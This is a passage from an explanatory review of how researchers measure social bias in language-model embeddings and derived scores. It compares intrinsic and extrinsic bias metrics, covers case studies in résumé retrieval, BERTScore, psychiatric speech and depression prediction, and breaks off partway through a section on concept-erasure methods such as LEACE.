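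Steed and colleagues changed the bias in a pretrained model to test whether its bias on a later task would also change. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, to identify people's occupations from about 400,000 online biographies with the pronouns removed. The intrinsic score was the corrected log-odds of "she" and "he" for each occupation. The extrinsic score compared how often the classifier recognised the occupation of women and of men.

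The two scores correlated at 0.43 across the 28 occupations. But when Steed and colleagues replaced the pretrained weights with random ones before fine-tuning, the pattern of bias across occupations hardly changed, correlating at 0.93 with the original. Debiasing the embeddings before fine-tuning also made little difference, and male surgeons were still 1.3 times as likely as female surgeons to have their occupation recognised.

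Most of the original correlation came from the biographies, which reflect the same culture as the pretraining text. In a regression, a 10% rise in women's share of an occupation's biographies was associated with a 6.5% rise in the ratio of women's to men's recognition rates. A 0.3 drop in the intrinsic score, about the drop that debiasing produced for nurses, was associated with a change of only 0.5% in that ratio.

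In a second task, flagging toxic Wikipedia comments, pretraining still mattered when Steed and colleagues removed every mention of 50 identity terms, such as "gay", from the fine-tuning data. The pretrained model's pattern of bias correlated with its original pattern at 0.93, compared with 0.09 for a model with random starting weights. Pretraining evidently supplies what the fine-tuning data leave out. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) also reports that debiasing can survive later fine-tuning, but its debiasing method was to fine-tune the model on a related task, which changes the model more than editing embeddings does.

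### Scores that measured different things

A weak correlation might mean that bias does not carry over to later results, or that the two scores measured different biases. In Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues' study, some of the WEAT word lists compare mathematics with the arts, while WinoBias is about occupations. A model could associate men with mathematics without associating them with carpentry.

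Even two intrinsic scores for the same bias can disagree. In *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*, Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2021) used SEAT to score 20 random sets of occupations for gender bias, with several templates that were supposed to be neutral. If the templates were neutral, the scores from each should have ranked the sets in much the same order. But when SEAT used BERT's vector for the opening marker, many correlations between templates were weak and some were negative. "There is the …" and "The … is there" had a slightly negative correlation, although they contain the same words. Scores were more consistent across templates when SEAT used the hidden state of the inserted word.

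Delobelle and colleagues also compared intrinsic scores with bias in the biography task across five models. Some correlations were strong, but with only five models, a correlation below about 0.88 could be due to chance.

The choice of test texts matters as much. Orgad and Belinkov used a probe to score how easily gender can be extracted from a model's hidden states. They compared this score with one extrinsic score for the biography task, across models trained in different ways. The probe-based score explained 57% of the variation in the extrinsic score (r² = 0.567) when they computed it on the biographies, and 2.5% when they computed it on WinoBias sentences.

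Extrinsic scores can be unstable too. Orgad and Belinkov correlated the precision gap in each occupation with women's share of that occupation in the training data. For the same classifier, the correlation was 0.71 on the original test set and −0.89 on a test set with equal numbers of women and men in each occupation.

Suppose a classifier recognises 90% of female nurses and 80% of male nurses, and wrongly labels as nurses 2% of the 1,000 women and 1% of the 1,000 men in other jobs. With 90 female and 10 male nurses, precision is 80% (81/101) for women and 44% (8/18) for men. With 50 nurses of each gender, it is 69% (45/65) for women and 80% (40/50) for men. The gap reverses only because the mix of people has changed, so a low correlation with an intrinsic score doesn't always mean the intrinsic score is flawed.

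The two scores sometimes correlate better when they measure more similar things. When Cao and colleagues rebuilt their WEAT-like score with toxic words instead of unpleasant ones, its correlation with gender bias in the toxicity of generated text rose from 0.21 to 0.91. Restricting the stereotype comparison to racial groups that both tests covered raised one correlation only from −0.08 to 0.19, which was still not significant.

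Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, tested this explanation more thoroughly. They repeated Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues' English experiments with 45 embeddings per setting, and took the WEAT word lists from each task's test data. For WinoBias, the lists contained the dataset's own occupations and the pronouns "he", "him", "she" and "her".

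| Task | WEAT word lists | Correlation with extrinsic bias |
|---|---|---|
| Coreference, gender | Original | −0.22 to 0.11 |
| Coreference, gender | From the task | 0.83 to 0.91 |
| Hate speech, gender | From the task | −0.14 to 0.33 |
| Hate speech, race | From the task | −0.23 to 0.24 |

Matching the words raised the correlation from almost none to strong for coreference, but changed it little for hate speech. Katô and Miyao suggest that this is because coreference on WinoBias is essentially linking an occupation with a pronoun, which is close to what WEAT measures. A tweet can contain a hateful word without being hate speech, so a classifier has to use more than the associations of single words.

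The coreference result is also less general than it looks. When Katô and Miyao changed the words in the test, they also changed which words' bias they raised and lowered. In the matched condition, they moved WinoBias occupations towards or away from gendered words, and both scores changed. This shows that WEAT can track a deliberate change to the words a task depends on, but not that it can rank embeddings nobody has edited. Even when WEAT was zero, the coreference system's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was about 0.1 higher on stereotyped sentences.

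### The same measure before and after prompting

The early studies of transformers mostly fine-tuned them, but researchers now more often give a model instructions and leave its weights alone. Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, tested whether bias carries over in that setting. To avoid mismatched scores, they used one measure throughout:

selection bias = share of times the model picks an occupation when the pronoun is male − share when it is female

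If a model picks "carpenter" in 80% of the relevant sentences with "he" and 30% of those with "she", the selection bias is 50 points. A negative score means the model links the occupation with women. The model's overall bias is the average of these scores, ignoring their signs.

The study used chat-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Falcon 40B and Mistral 7B. Each model first resolved the pronouns in 3,160 WinoBias sentences by continuing a text, which gave the intrinsic score. It then answered multiple-choice questions about the same sentences, with "Unknown" as a third option, after seeing either no worked examples or three. In half the sentences, the pronoun could refer to either person.

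Across the 40 occupations, Sivakumar and colleagues found that the scores before and after prompting correlated at 0.94 or more in all four models. The correlation was at least 0.96 in the two models they also tested without chat tuning, and 0.98 when Llama 8B reasoned step by step. It stayed at 0.90 or above when they gave Llama 8B 20 to 100 examples, even ones that contradicted the stereotypes.

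These correlations are strong evidence that the models kept the same overall lean, but weaker evidence about individual occupations. WinoBias has 20 occupations that employ mostly men and 20 that employ mostly women, with few in between. Suppose the male-dominated ones score about +30 in both settings and the female-dominated ones about −30, with unrelated random variation around these values (a standard deviation of 8). The correlation would be

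30² / (30² + 8²) ≈ 0.93

although knowing that a carpenter scores higher than a lawyer in one setting would reveal nothing about their order in the other. The sentences were also the same before and after prompting. The study therefore tests carry-over to a new question format, which is much easier than carry-over to a new task.

For groups other than women and men, Sivakumar and colleagues gave Llama 8B questions from BBQ-lite, which test whether a model blames one group more often than another:

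| Characteristic | Correlation without examples | Correlation with three examples |
|---|---|---|
| Socio-economic status | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Age | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Physical appearance | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Religion | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Sexual orientation | 0.47 | 0.69 |
| Nationality | 0.42 | 0.66 |

Each correlation covers only the groups within one characteristic, with five runs per group. Age has two groups, old and not old, so a correlation near 1 means little more than that the same group scored higher in both settings. Sivakumar and colleagues also report only the characteristics with statistically significant results, so carry-over may be weaker for the others.

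### Trying to prompt the bias away

Sivakumar and colleagues then tried several instructions meant to reduce the bias. Asking for answers that promote gender equality lowered Llama 8B's overall bias on WinoBias only from 27.8 to 25.8 points. Asking the model to explain possible stereotypes first, or to reconsider its answer, raised the bias to between 29 and 30 points.

Two methods had larger effects. One has the model reason about the sentence with neutral placeholders before it receives the original words. The other puts reversed stereotypes in the prompt, such as a statement that all flutists are men. The table gives the overall bias in points, followed by the correlation with the intrinsic scores in brackets.

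| Model | No debiasing | Neutral placeholders | Reversed stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 27.8 (0.98) | 5.7 (0.69) | 18.1 (−0.62) |
| Llama 3 70B | 9.9 (0.94) | 6.0 (0.88) | 29.0 (−0.80) |
| Falcon 40B | 28.2 (0.97) | 18.0 (0.93) | 15.5 (0.87) |
| Mistral 7B | 27.8 (0.98) | 16.4 (0.95) | 15.9 (−0.56) |

(Mistral's figures without debiasing match Llama 8B's to the second decimal throughout, which is probably a copying error.)

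Placeholders reduced the bias in all four models, though by very different amounts. They also lowered Falcon's accuracy on the unambiguous sentences from 93% to 77%. Reversed stereotypes nearly tripled the bias in Llama 70B, which had been the least biased model, because it followed them too closely and became biased in the opposite direction.

The results on BBQ-lite were just as uneven. With placeholders, Llama 8B's correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.08 for nationality but only from 0.98 to 0.97 for age. Having the model play a role and then reflect on its answer cut its accuracy on questions about sexual orientation from 92% to 54%. Sivakumar and colleagues suggest that models with better reasoning respond better to debiasing prompts. That is plausible, but four models are too few to establish it, and all four are weak by current standards.

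### Direction, size and cause

A correlation does not measure how large a bias is. If four occupations have intrinsic scores of 40, 20, −20 and −40, and prompting reduces these to 4, 2, −2 and −4, the correlation is a perfect 1 even though nine-tenths of the bias is gone. In Llama 70B, prompting more than halved the overall bias, from 22.0 to 9.9 points, but the correlation was still 0.94. In an earlier version of the work, *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models*, Mackraz, Sivakumar and colleagues (2024) tested Llama 8B with instructions to promote equality and with instructions to embrace misogyny. The overall bias was 25.8 points with the equality instructions and 32.8 with the misogyny instructions, while the correlations were 0.96 and 0.97.

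The intrinsic score is also not a good guide to choosing between models, despite the high correlations within each model. Llama 8B had the highest intrinsic bias of the four, at 36.9 points, followed by Mistral at 34.1, Falcon at 29.5 and Llama 70B at 22.0. After three worked examples, Llama 70B was still the least biased, at 11.2 points, but Llama 8B had less bias (25.7) than Falcon (27.1) or Mistral (29.2). Someone who rejected Llama 8B for its intrinsic score and chose Falcon or Mistral instead would have ended up with a slightly more biased model.

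A correlation does not show that the intrinsic bias causes the later one. Sivakumar and colleagues say they make no causal claim. To test causation, researchers would have to change the intrinsic bias and see whether the later results change. Steed and colleagues did this for fine-tuned models and found little effect, even though the two scores had correlated at the start.

### From prompts to frozen embeddings

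Prompting probably allows more of a model's bias to carry over into later results than fine-tuning does, because it does not change the model's weights. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights using thousands of labelled examples, and the gender patterns in those examples can replace what the model learned before. A prompted model keeps the weights that linked "carpenter" with "he", although the new input may lead it to use them differently.

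Researchers who extract embeddings usually leave the model's weights unchanged too, so it is reasonable to infer that an association in the model can survive extraction, although Sivakumar and colleagues did not test embeddings. Other evidence suggests that freezing the weights is not enough to make an intrinsic score predictive. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues froze their word vectors and still found no reliable correlation. Cao and colleagues appear to have generated text without fine-tuning the models, and their correlations for that text were mixed.

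As with dialect, whether a bias score predicts bias in later results depends a lot on how the study uses the embeddings. Computing a cosine score involves no further training that could remove an association. A regression or classifier fitted to the embeddings can learn to ignore the association or amplify it. The systems that Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues trained on top of fixed vectors could do the same.

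A published bias score is most informative when it comes from the same model version, layer and pooling rule as the study's features, and was measured with words close to the study's subject. Few published scores meet these conditions. A StereoSet score, for example, comes from token probabilities, so there is little reason to expect it to predict errors in the cosine similarity between embeddings of two interview transcripts. Researchers can still use it to choose which groups and stereotypes to test first, but a good score doesn't make those tests unnecessary.

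## Measuring bias in the study's own results

Researchers can best find out whether bias affects a study by looking for it in the study's own data. They compare groups on the derived feature, then on its error, and finally on the estimate the study was meant to produce. Repeating the comparison with simpler features, such as word counts, helps show whether the pretrained model is the cause of any differences.

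### From a biased score to a biased estimate

Suppose a psychiatric study scores the coherence of people's speech, and AAE speakers score 0.05 lower on average than SAE speakers. The gap might be real, or the score might be wrong for one group. To find out, the researcher can ask clinicians to rate a random sample of speakers from each group, put the ratings on the same scale as the scores, and compute each speaker's error:

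error = model's score − clinicians' rating

If the error averages −0.05 for AAE speakers and zero for SAE speakers, the whole 0.05 gap between the groups is an artefact. With 100 rated speakers per group and a standard deviation of 0.1 in the errors, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in average error is about ±0.028. That is precise enough to detect a difference of 0.05 but not one of 0.02.

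An artefact in the score does not always change the study's result. Suppose the study compares patients with healthy controls. If AAE speakers make up the same share of both, the shift cancels out. If they make up 60% of the patients and 30% of the controls, it adds

−0.05 × (0.60 − 0.30) = −0.015

to the difference. A true difference of −0.030 would then appear as −0.045, half as large again. Estimating the difference separately within each dialect removes this distortion, provided the shift is the same for patients and controls. The researcher can then report how far the estimate moved.

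If the scores contain more random error for one group, every correlation with them is weaker in that group, and a relation that holds for everyone may seem to hold only for the other group.

Control features, such as sentence length or plain word counts, help to locate the cause of a gap between groups. If either produces the same gap, the pretrained model is unlikely to be the only cause. If the gap appears only with embeddings, the model is the most likely cause, although embeddings may also capture real differences that word counts miss.

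### Ranking résumés by similarity

Labour economists test employers for discrimination by answering job advertisements with invented résumés that differ only in a detail such as the applicant's name. Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, ran a similar test on three embedding models. They put different names at the top of 554 real résumés and computed each résumé's cosine similarity to the job descriptions for the same occupation, from a set of 571. The models are tuned versions of Mistral 7B and were among the best open models for document search in April 2024, so the study's exact figures are now dated.

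Wilson and Caliskan first checked that the score did its job. Without names, résumés scored 0.044 higher on average against descriptions from their own occupation than against others. For each description, they then selected the 10% of résumés with the highest similarity and tested whether the groups were equally represented. Nine occupations and three models gave 27 tests per comparison:

| Comparison | First group favoured | Second group favoured | No significant difference |
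|---|---|---|---|
| White and Black names | 85.1% | 8.6% | 6.3% |
| Male and female names | 51.9% | 11.1% | 37.0% |
| White men and Black men | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| White women and Black women | 48.1% | 25.9% | 26% |
| Black women and Black men | 66.7% | 14.8% | 18.5% |
| White men and White women | 18.5% | 25.9% | 55.6% |
| White and Black names of equal frequency | 22.2% | 51.9% | 25.9% |

(Some figures in the first row do not match a whole number of tests out of 27, so that row may pool several cut-offs.)

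Black men did worst by far, which a study of race alone or gender alone would have understated. But the result for race depended on how common the names were. In the main tests, the White names were about 5.5 times as common in a large text collection as the Black male names, because the White population of the United States is about 5.5 times as large as the Black one. When Wilson and Caliskan used White names that were as rare as the Black ones, the models favoured Black names in about half of the tests, so the last row reverses the first. Name frequency had also distorted WEAT in van Loon and colleagues' study of tweets.

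The first version is closer to what real applicants would face, while the second is closer to a test of race itself. However, the White names that are rare enough to match in the second version, such as Wilbert and Bennie, may suggest an older person. The frequency counts are also crude because they include every use of a word. "May" appears 281 million times in the collection, more often than "John", presumably because of the month.

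The percentages count significant tests and do not measure the size of the gaps. A small gap in similarity can matter a lot when only the highest-scoring documents are selected. Suppose two equally large groups have bell-shaped scores whose averages differ by a tenth of a standard deviation, which many researchers would ignore. A cut-off at the top 10% selects 10.9% of one group and 9.2% of the other. A cut-off at the top 1% selects 1.14% and 0.88%, so members of the favoured group are 30% more likely to be selected. A researcher who uses similarity to select documents should therefore compare the groups among the selected documents as well as their average scores.

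As with SEAT's templates, the chi-square tests may also overstate the evidence, because the same 40 names per group appear on every résumé and each appearance is counted as a separate observation. Using the name as the unit of analysis would guard against this.

The preferences did not follow occupational stereotypes either. Only one model, GritLM, significantly favored female names, and the occupations in which it did so included engineering, where women hold 15% of the jobs. A word-list test that linked men with engineering would probably have predicted the opposite. Deleting names would not make real résumés neutral because, as Wilson and Caliskan point out, schools, addresses and word choice can also reveal an applicant's group.

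### Scoring a text against a reference

Other studies use similarity to judge how well a text matches a reference. BERTScore, a common measure for evaluating machine translations and summaries, pairs each token in one text with the most similar token in the other and averages the cosines between the paired tokens' hidden states. In *BERTScore is Unfair* (2022), one reference reads "The CEO helped the nurse because the nurse needed help". BERTScore gave 72.5 out of 100 to a version ending in "she needed help" and 53.4 to one ending in "he needed help", although the reference does not mention the nurse's gender. MoverScore, a related measure, also treated the pronouns differently in another sentence about a nurse, matching "she" with "nurse" but "he" with "the".

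The paper tests ten measures on pairs of sentences that differ only in the group they mention. The bias score for N pairs is the average gap, ignoring its direction:

bias = (1/N) Σᵢ |score of first versionᵢ − score of second versionᵢ|

Five of the measures serve as controls because they use no pretrained model. BLEU, for instance, counts the word sequences that two texts share, and METEOR also accepts some inexact matches. The table shows the average gaps in points, with BERTScore running on its default model:

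| Attribute | Pairs | BERTScore | METEOR | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 396 | 6.99 | 1.08 | 0.10 |
| Race | 179 | 2.59 | 2.79 | 0.19 |
| Religion | 105 | 4.63 | 4.08 | 0.61 |
| Physical appearance | 62 | 7.94 | 3.41 | 0.94 |
| Age | 71 | 8.23 | 6.03 | 2.35 |
| Socio-economic status | 130 | 7.40 | 5.46 | 2.79 |

The controls leave little doubt that the pretrained model causes the gender gap, but the evidence is weaker for the other attributes. METEOR's gap for race was slightly larger than BERTScore's, and its gaps for religion, age and socio-economic status were not much smaller. In these pairs, the swapped words often change the sentence more than a pronoun does, and some change its meaning. For example, one neutral reference replaces "apartment" with "house", which is closer in meaning to some homes than to others, so a fair measure could score the two versions differently.

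The controls are useful for diagnosis but would be poor replacements for measures like BERTScore, which agree better with human judgements of quality. BLEU treats "he" and "she" equally partly because it cannot associate either word with "nurse". The points are also hard to compare between measures, because the paper rescales each one so that its lowest and highest scores on the test sentences become 0 and 100. If those sentences all closely resemble their references, a seven-point gap may be small on the original scale.

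Whether the direction of the gaps matters depends on the study. When the paper subtracts the counter-stereotyped version's score from the stereotyped version's and keeps the sign, the gender gap falls from 7.0 to 4.4 points for BERTScore and from 13.2 to 1.7 for MoverScore. Most of MoverScore's errors evidently cancel out over many sentences, but they would still harm a study that relies on the scores of individual texts.

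The same paper tests a remedy for gender bias. It inserts adapters, small trainable modules, into each layer of the model and leaves the original weights alone. Training minimises the sum of two penalties:

loss = [M(c₁, r) − M(c₂, r)]² + [M₀(p, h) − M(p, h)]²

M is the score with the adapters and M₀ is the score without them. In the first term, c₁ is a sentence, c₂ is its gender-swapped copy, and r is a neutral version. This penalty grows when c₁ and c₂ get different scores. In the second term, p and h are an ordinary pair of sentences, and the penalty keeps M close to M₀. Each term had about 400,000 training examples.

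| Measure and model | Gender bias before | Gender bias after | Agreement with human ratings of translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore, BERT-base | 8.73 | 4.21 | 0.796 to 0.794 |
| BERTScore, BERT-large | 4.39 | 2.69 | 0.796 to 0.792 |
| BLEURT, BERT-base | 29.97 | 10.46 | 0.766 to 0.807 |
| BARTScore, BART-base | 3.67 | 2.35 | 0.775 to 0.767 |

The adapters cut the bias by between a third and two-thirds with little loss of accuracy. Replacing BERT-large with a version trained from scratch on gender-swapped text worked better for BERTScore, lowering its bias to 2.09, but this method requires a separate model for each kind of bias. Even with adapters, BERTScore on BERT-base had about four times METEOR's gender gap. The training examples also closely resemble the test, since both compare gender-swapped sentences with a neutral reference. The results therefore don't establish that the adapters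 would help with dialect or with less explicit signs of gender.

### Coherence and sentence length

*Racial and Ethnic Biases in Computational Approaches to Psychopathology* (Hitczenko, Cowan and colleagues, 2021) compared racial groups on the coherence scores that psychiatry researchers compute from speech. The participants were people at high risk of psychosis and healthy controls. Black speakers got lower coherence scores than White speakers whether or not they were at risk. Black participants with no symptoms tended to get scores that suggested thought disorder.

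In the original study, *Automated coherence measures fail to index thought disorder in individuals at risk* (Hitczenko, Cowan and colleagues, 2021), sociodemographic differences on some measures were larger than the difference between at-risk and healthy participants, as Palaniyappan (2021) notes in *More than a biomarker*. Palaniyappan also notes that the sample was small, and the exact sizes of these differences are therefore uncertain.

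Hitczenko and colleagues traced the racial gap to sentence length. Black participants tended to use shorter sentences, and the algorithm gave shorter sentences lower scores. Simple geometry can produce this effect when a sentence's vector is the average of its word vectors. Suppose all the words a person uses share a topic part of length 1 and otherwise vary independently, with total variance v. The cosine between two sentences of n words is then roughly

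cos ≈ 1 / (1 + v/n)

If v is 4, two 16-word sentences have a cosine of about 0.80, and two eight-word sentences about 0.67. The speaker with shorter sentences looks less coherent, although both speakers stay on topic equally well.

Sentence length, a simple control feature, revealed this problem, which no test for stereotypes would have found. A researcher could reduce it by comparing stretches of speech with equal numbers of words. They could also add sentence length to the regression, but short sentences may be a symptom in some patients, and adjusting for them would then remove part of what the study is meant to measure. Looking at healthy participants separately helps, because illness cannot explain a racial gap among them.

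Other social differences can make a coherence score seem more useful than it is. Palaniyappan gives the example of people who left school early. If they are more likely to develop psychosis and also have lower coherence scores, the scores may predict psychosis only because they reflect schooling, and the prediction will fail where nearly everyone finishes school. Comparing the score's predictions with those from years of schooling alone would reveal this.

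Some errors arise before a language model processes the text. Hitczenko and colleagues cite evidence that automatic speech recognition makes about twice as many errors for Black speakers as for White speakers. Researchers who use automatic transcripts can compare them with manual ones for some speakers in each group to measure how much of the gap between groups comes from transcription.

### When simple features fail too

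The best example of a control feature set comes from research on depression. For *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*, Rai, Stade and colleagues (2024) recruited Black and White Facebook users in the United States and had them complete the PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire. The sample had 868 people, matched on age and gender. The researchers then trained some models on White users' posts and others on Black users' posts to predict the questionnaire scores.

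One feature set consisted of embeddings from BERT, which dates from 2018. The other, which needs no pretrained language model, combined short word sequences, word categories from a dictionary, and topics, meaning groups of words that tend to occur together. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual scores for users whose posts the model had not seen in training:

| Features and training posts | White users | Black users |
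|---|---|---|
| Word-based, trained on White users | 0.392 | 0.132 |
| Word-based, trained on Black users | 0.204 | 0.126 |
| BERT, trained on White users | 0.347 | 0.104 |
| BERT, trained on Black users | 0.161 | 0.058 |

The BERT model trained on White users' posts explained about 12% of the variation in depression among White users and 1% among Black users. A gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance with about 434 people in each group, a size that fits the published p-values. The word-based features lost just as much accuracy, so the pretrained model cannot be the whole explanation. Without that comparison, a researcher might well have blamed BERT's training text.

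White users with more severe depression used "I", "me" and "my" more often, while Black users' use of these words did not vary with depression. Five of the 23 negative-emotion topics linked to depression in the whole sample, including those about worthlessness and not belonging, showed the same pattern. A model that relies on these words and topics would therefore predict depression less well for Black users. Rai and colleagues suggest that depression may not show in Black people's language, or that it may show in features they did not examine, such as tone of voice.

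According to two published replies, the first suggestion goes too far. In *Do "Black individuals" really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, De Freitas (2024) argues that people may hide depression in public posts, especially if they expect prejudice, and express it in private messages or therapy. De Freitas also notes that BERT was trained only on books and Wikipedia, and that the training data for newer models probably includes more writing by Black authors. The argument about hiding depression fits the data well because it would explain why both feature sets failed, but BERT's training data does not explain why the word-based features did equally badly.

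Wang (2024), in *Large language models for depression prediction*, recommends fine-tuning BERT or a larger model instead of using fixed embeddings. That might find patterns that the study missed, but neither reply reports a new experiment, so it is unclear whether the racial gap would shrink. Wang also complains that Rai and colleagues left out details such as the sizes of the training and test sets, and finds it odd that models trained on Black users' posts did better on White users. Models usually do best on the kind of text they were trained on, but with 434 people per group, chance alone would produce a difference as large as that between 0.204 and 0.126 about one time in four. The corresponding difference for BERT, between 0.161 and 0.058, would arise by chance about one time in eight, so neither difference needs a special explanation.

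The correlations leave other explanations open. A correlation depends on how much people differ as well as on how accurate the predictions are. Suppose the prediction errors have a standard deviation of 10 points in both groups, while the true scores have a standard deviation of 4 in one group and 2 in the other. The correlations would be 0.37 and 0.20, although the errors are the same size. The questionnaire could also work differently in the two groups, because it relies on people's own reports. Researchers should therefore report the correlation, the average error, the spread of the errors and the spread of the true scores for each group.

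If a score based on Facebook posts tracks depression in White users but hardly tracks it in Black users, researchers cannot use it to compare the two groups, whatever the cause of the difference. Removing information about race from the embeddings would not fix this.

### A psychosis study that found little demographic bias

Some checks find no problem. *Predicting PANSS symptoms in schizophrenia spectrum disorders using speech only* (He, Kirdun and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of 453 patients from ten countries to predict clinicians' ratings of eight symptoms, each on a scale from 1 to 7. The study used no transcripts, and its embeddings came from a model trained on the sound of speech in many languages, so the results do not carry over directly to embeddings of text. Simpler acoustic features, such as pitch, loudness and pauses, worked better than the embeddings for two of the eight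 symptoms.

The size of the errors was not related to age or education for any symptom. It differed by sex only for social withdrawal, one of the two symptoms for which He and colleagues used the simpler features. Predictions of social withdrawal were worse for men. The study is the largest of its kind, and similar studies should run the same checks.

The bias checks are still fairly weak evidence that the predictions are fair. He and colleagues did not collect data on race or ethnicity, the characteristics behind the largest gaps in the text-based studies. Only about a tenth of the patients were in the test set. If the checks used that set, as seems likely, they covered about 45 people. With that sample size, a correlation would have to exceed roughly 0.29 to be significant, even without correcting for multiple tests.

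The predictions were also not very accurate. For delusions, the typical error was 1.53 points per patient, and the model explained 18% of the variation. Predicting the average rating for every patient would have given a typical error of 1.68. When a model improves so little on the average, its errors mostly reflect how far patients are from that average, so equal errors across groups are weaker evidence that it is unbiased.

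The checks measured the size of each error but not its direction, so they could miss a consistent bias. In an extra test on five new patients, clinicians had rated the patients' hallucinations between 3 and 5, but every prediction was between 0.9 and 1.5. Because all the predictions were too low, a comparison between these patients and a healthier group would have missed most of the real difference.

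In the main data, errors grew with symptom severity for every item except social withdrawal. This could produce differences between groups even if the model makes the same errors for equally ill people. If patients from one clinic are more severely ill and the model underestimates severe symptoms, that clinic's average estimate will be too low. Errors were consistently larger for French and Chinese speakers than for speakers of German, Dutch or Spanish. The French patients and some of the Chinese patients also had much more severe delusions than most other patients, so severity may explain part of the language gap. Comparing errors among patients with similar ratings would help separate the effects of severity and language.

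### Surprisal and different readers

To look for differential error in a reading study, the researcher can let the effect of surprisal on reading time vary between groups:

reading time = a + b · surprisal + c · group + d · (surprisal × group) + effects of word length and frequency

With group coded 0 or 1, b is the effect of surprisal in the first group and b + d is the effect in the second. If d is not zero, the groups may differ in how much they rely on prediction, or the model's surprisals may fit one group's expectations less well. Suppose one extra bit of true surprisal slows everyone by 3 milliseconds. If 90% of the variation in the model's surprisals reflects the first group's expectations, 60% reflects the second's, and the rest is random error, the estimated effects fall to 2.7 and 1.8 milliseconds. The second group then seems less sensitive to surprisal, although both groups are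 equally sensitive.

A cloze test can help distinguish between these explanations. People read a text with a missing word and guess the word, so their answers show what they expect. *Sociolectal Analysis of Pretrained Language Models* (Zhang et al., 2021) used English cloze answers from people who had reported their gender, age, education and race. The models it tested predicted some groups' answers much better than others', and did worst for young non-white men. Larger models had smaller gaps in some comparisons, though not in the BERT family. These models are at least five years old, so current ones may do better, but researchers can only find out by testing the model used in their own study.

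Readers can also differ in ways that demographic labels don't capture. In *Language models emulate certain cognitive profiles*, Haller and colleagues (2024) combined readers' reading times with their scores on a range of cognitive tests. Including these scores improved the predictions of reading times in most cases. A word's predictability generally had less effect on people with higher scores, and the models' surprisals best fitted the reading times of people with lower verbal intelligence. Researchers who compare university students with a broader sample could mistake this difference in fit for an effect of age or social class.

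Word length and frequency can serve as controls. If they, like surprisal, predict reading times less well in one group, that group's data may be noisier, for example because the eye tracker worked less reliably. If only surprisal predicts reading times less well in that group, researchers can next collect cloze answers from both groups for some of the study's sentences and check which group's answers the model predicts better.

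## Removing group information from embeddings

When group information in embeddings distorts a study's result, the researcher can try to remove that information. Concept erasure does this by transforming the embeddings after the model has produced them, so it takes little compute and doesn't change the model.

### Projecting out a gender direction

The oldest method deletes a single direction. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, built a gender direction g, scaled to length 1, from ten word pairs such as "she" and "he", much as An and colleagues later did for newer models. To neutralise a word vector w, they subtracted its component along g and rescaled what was left:

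w′ = (w − (w · g) g) / |w − (w · g) g|

The new vector is at exactly zero on the gender direction. Bolukbasi and colleagues neutralised words such as "nurse" but not words that are gendered by definition, such as "queen". They then made the words in pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" equally distant from every neutral word, so that "babysit" was no longer closer to "grandmother".

Removing gender information from embeddings requires deciding which words are gendered by definition. Bolukbasi and colleagues chose 218 with the help of a dictionary, then trained a classifier to extend the list to 6,449 words in a vocabulary of three million. They call the choice subjective and advise fitting it to the application. Equalising pairs such as "grandfather" and "grandmother" also loses some real differences in meaning, since only "grandfather" is used as a verb, as in "to grandfather a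 regulation".

To test their debiasing method, Bolukbasi and colleagues generated 150 analogies of the form "she is to X as he is to Y" from the Google News vectors and showed each one to ten crowd workers. The share of analogies that most workers judged to reflect a gender stereotype fell from 19% before debiasing to 6% afterwards. Debiasing changed scores on three standard benchmarks of word similarity and analogy by no more than 0.4 points.

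Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that much gender information remains after this treatment. They took the 500 words that leaned most towards "he" in the original vectors and the 500 that leaned most towards "she", then used a clustering algorithm to sort the debiased vectors into two groups. The groups matched the original lean of 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before debiasing. A nonlinear classifier trained on 1,000 of the debiased vectors predicted the original lean of 4,000 other words with 88.9% accuracy. Another method confines gender to one coordinate during training so that researchers can drop it. Its vectors gave 85.6% for clustering and 96.5% for the classifier.

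The reason is that deleting one direction hardly changes the similarity between most words. Suppose "nurse" and "receptionist" have a cosine of 0.60 and each lies 0.2 along the gender direction. That direction contributes only 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 to the cosine, which falls to 0.56 / 0.96, or about 0.58, after neutralising. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it still has the same neighbours. (Word pairs with little else in common can change more. By Bolukbasi and colleagues' calculation, the gender direction accounted for 67% of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball".)

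Some of the associations that Gonen and Goldberg recovered are not stereotypes. Their male-leaning words included "teammates" and "knee surgery", and their female-leaning words included "sew" and "diets", so a classifier could get many words right just by distinguishing sport from crafts and food. But a regression or classifier fitted to a study's embeddings could use the same groups of neighbouring words, so a position of zero on the gender direction is no evidence that gender has stopped affecting the results.

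### LEACE and linear guardedness

Later methods learn what to remove from labelled examples instead of word pairs. The most widely used is LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, which Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, designed to achieve linear guardedness. Embeddings are linearly guarded against an attribute, such as gender, when no linear classifier can predict the attribute from them better than a constant guess would. (Better here means a lower average loss, for logistic loss or any other convex loss.)

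Belrose and colleagues proved that linear classifiers cannot use embeddings to predict group if and only if all groups have the same mean embedding. A linear classifier gives each text the score a · x + b, where x is the text's embedding, so the average score over a group is a · (the group's mean embedding) + b. If the group means are equal, every linear score has the same average in every group, and a classifier can do no better than ignore the embedding. If two group means differ, a score along the line between them has a different average in each group, which a classifier can use to predict group.

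Many transformations would make the means equal. LEACE is the one that changes the embeddings least, as measured by the average squared distance. For two groups, the formula reduces to

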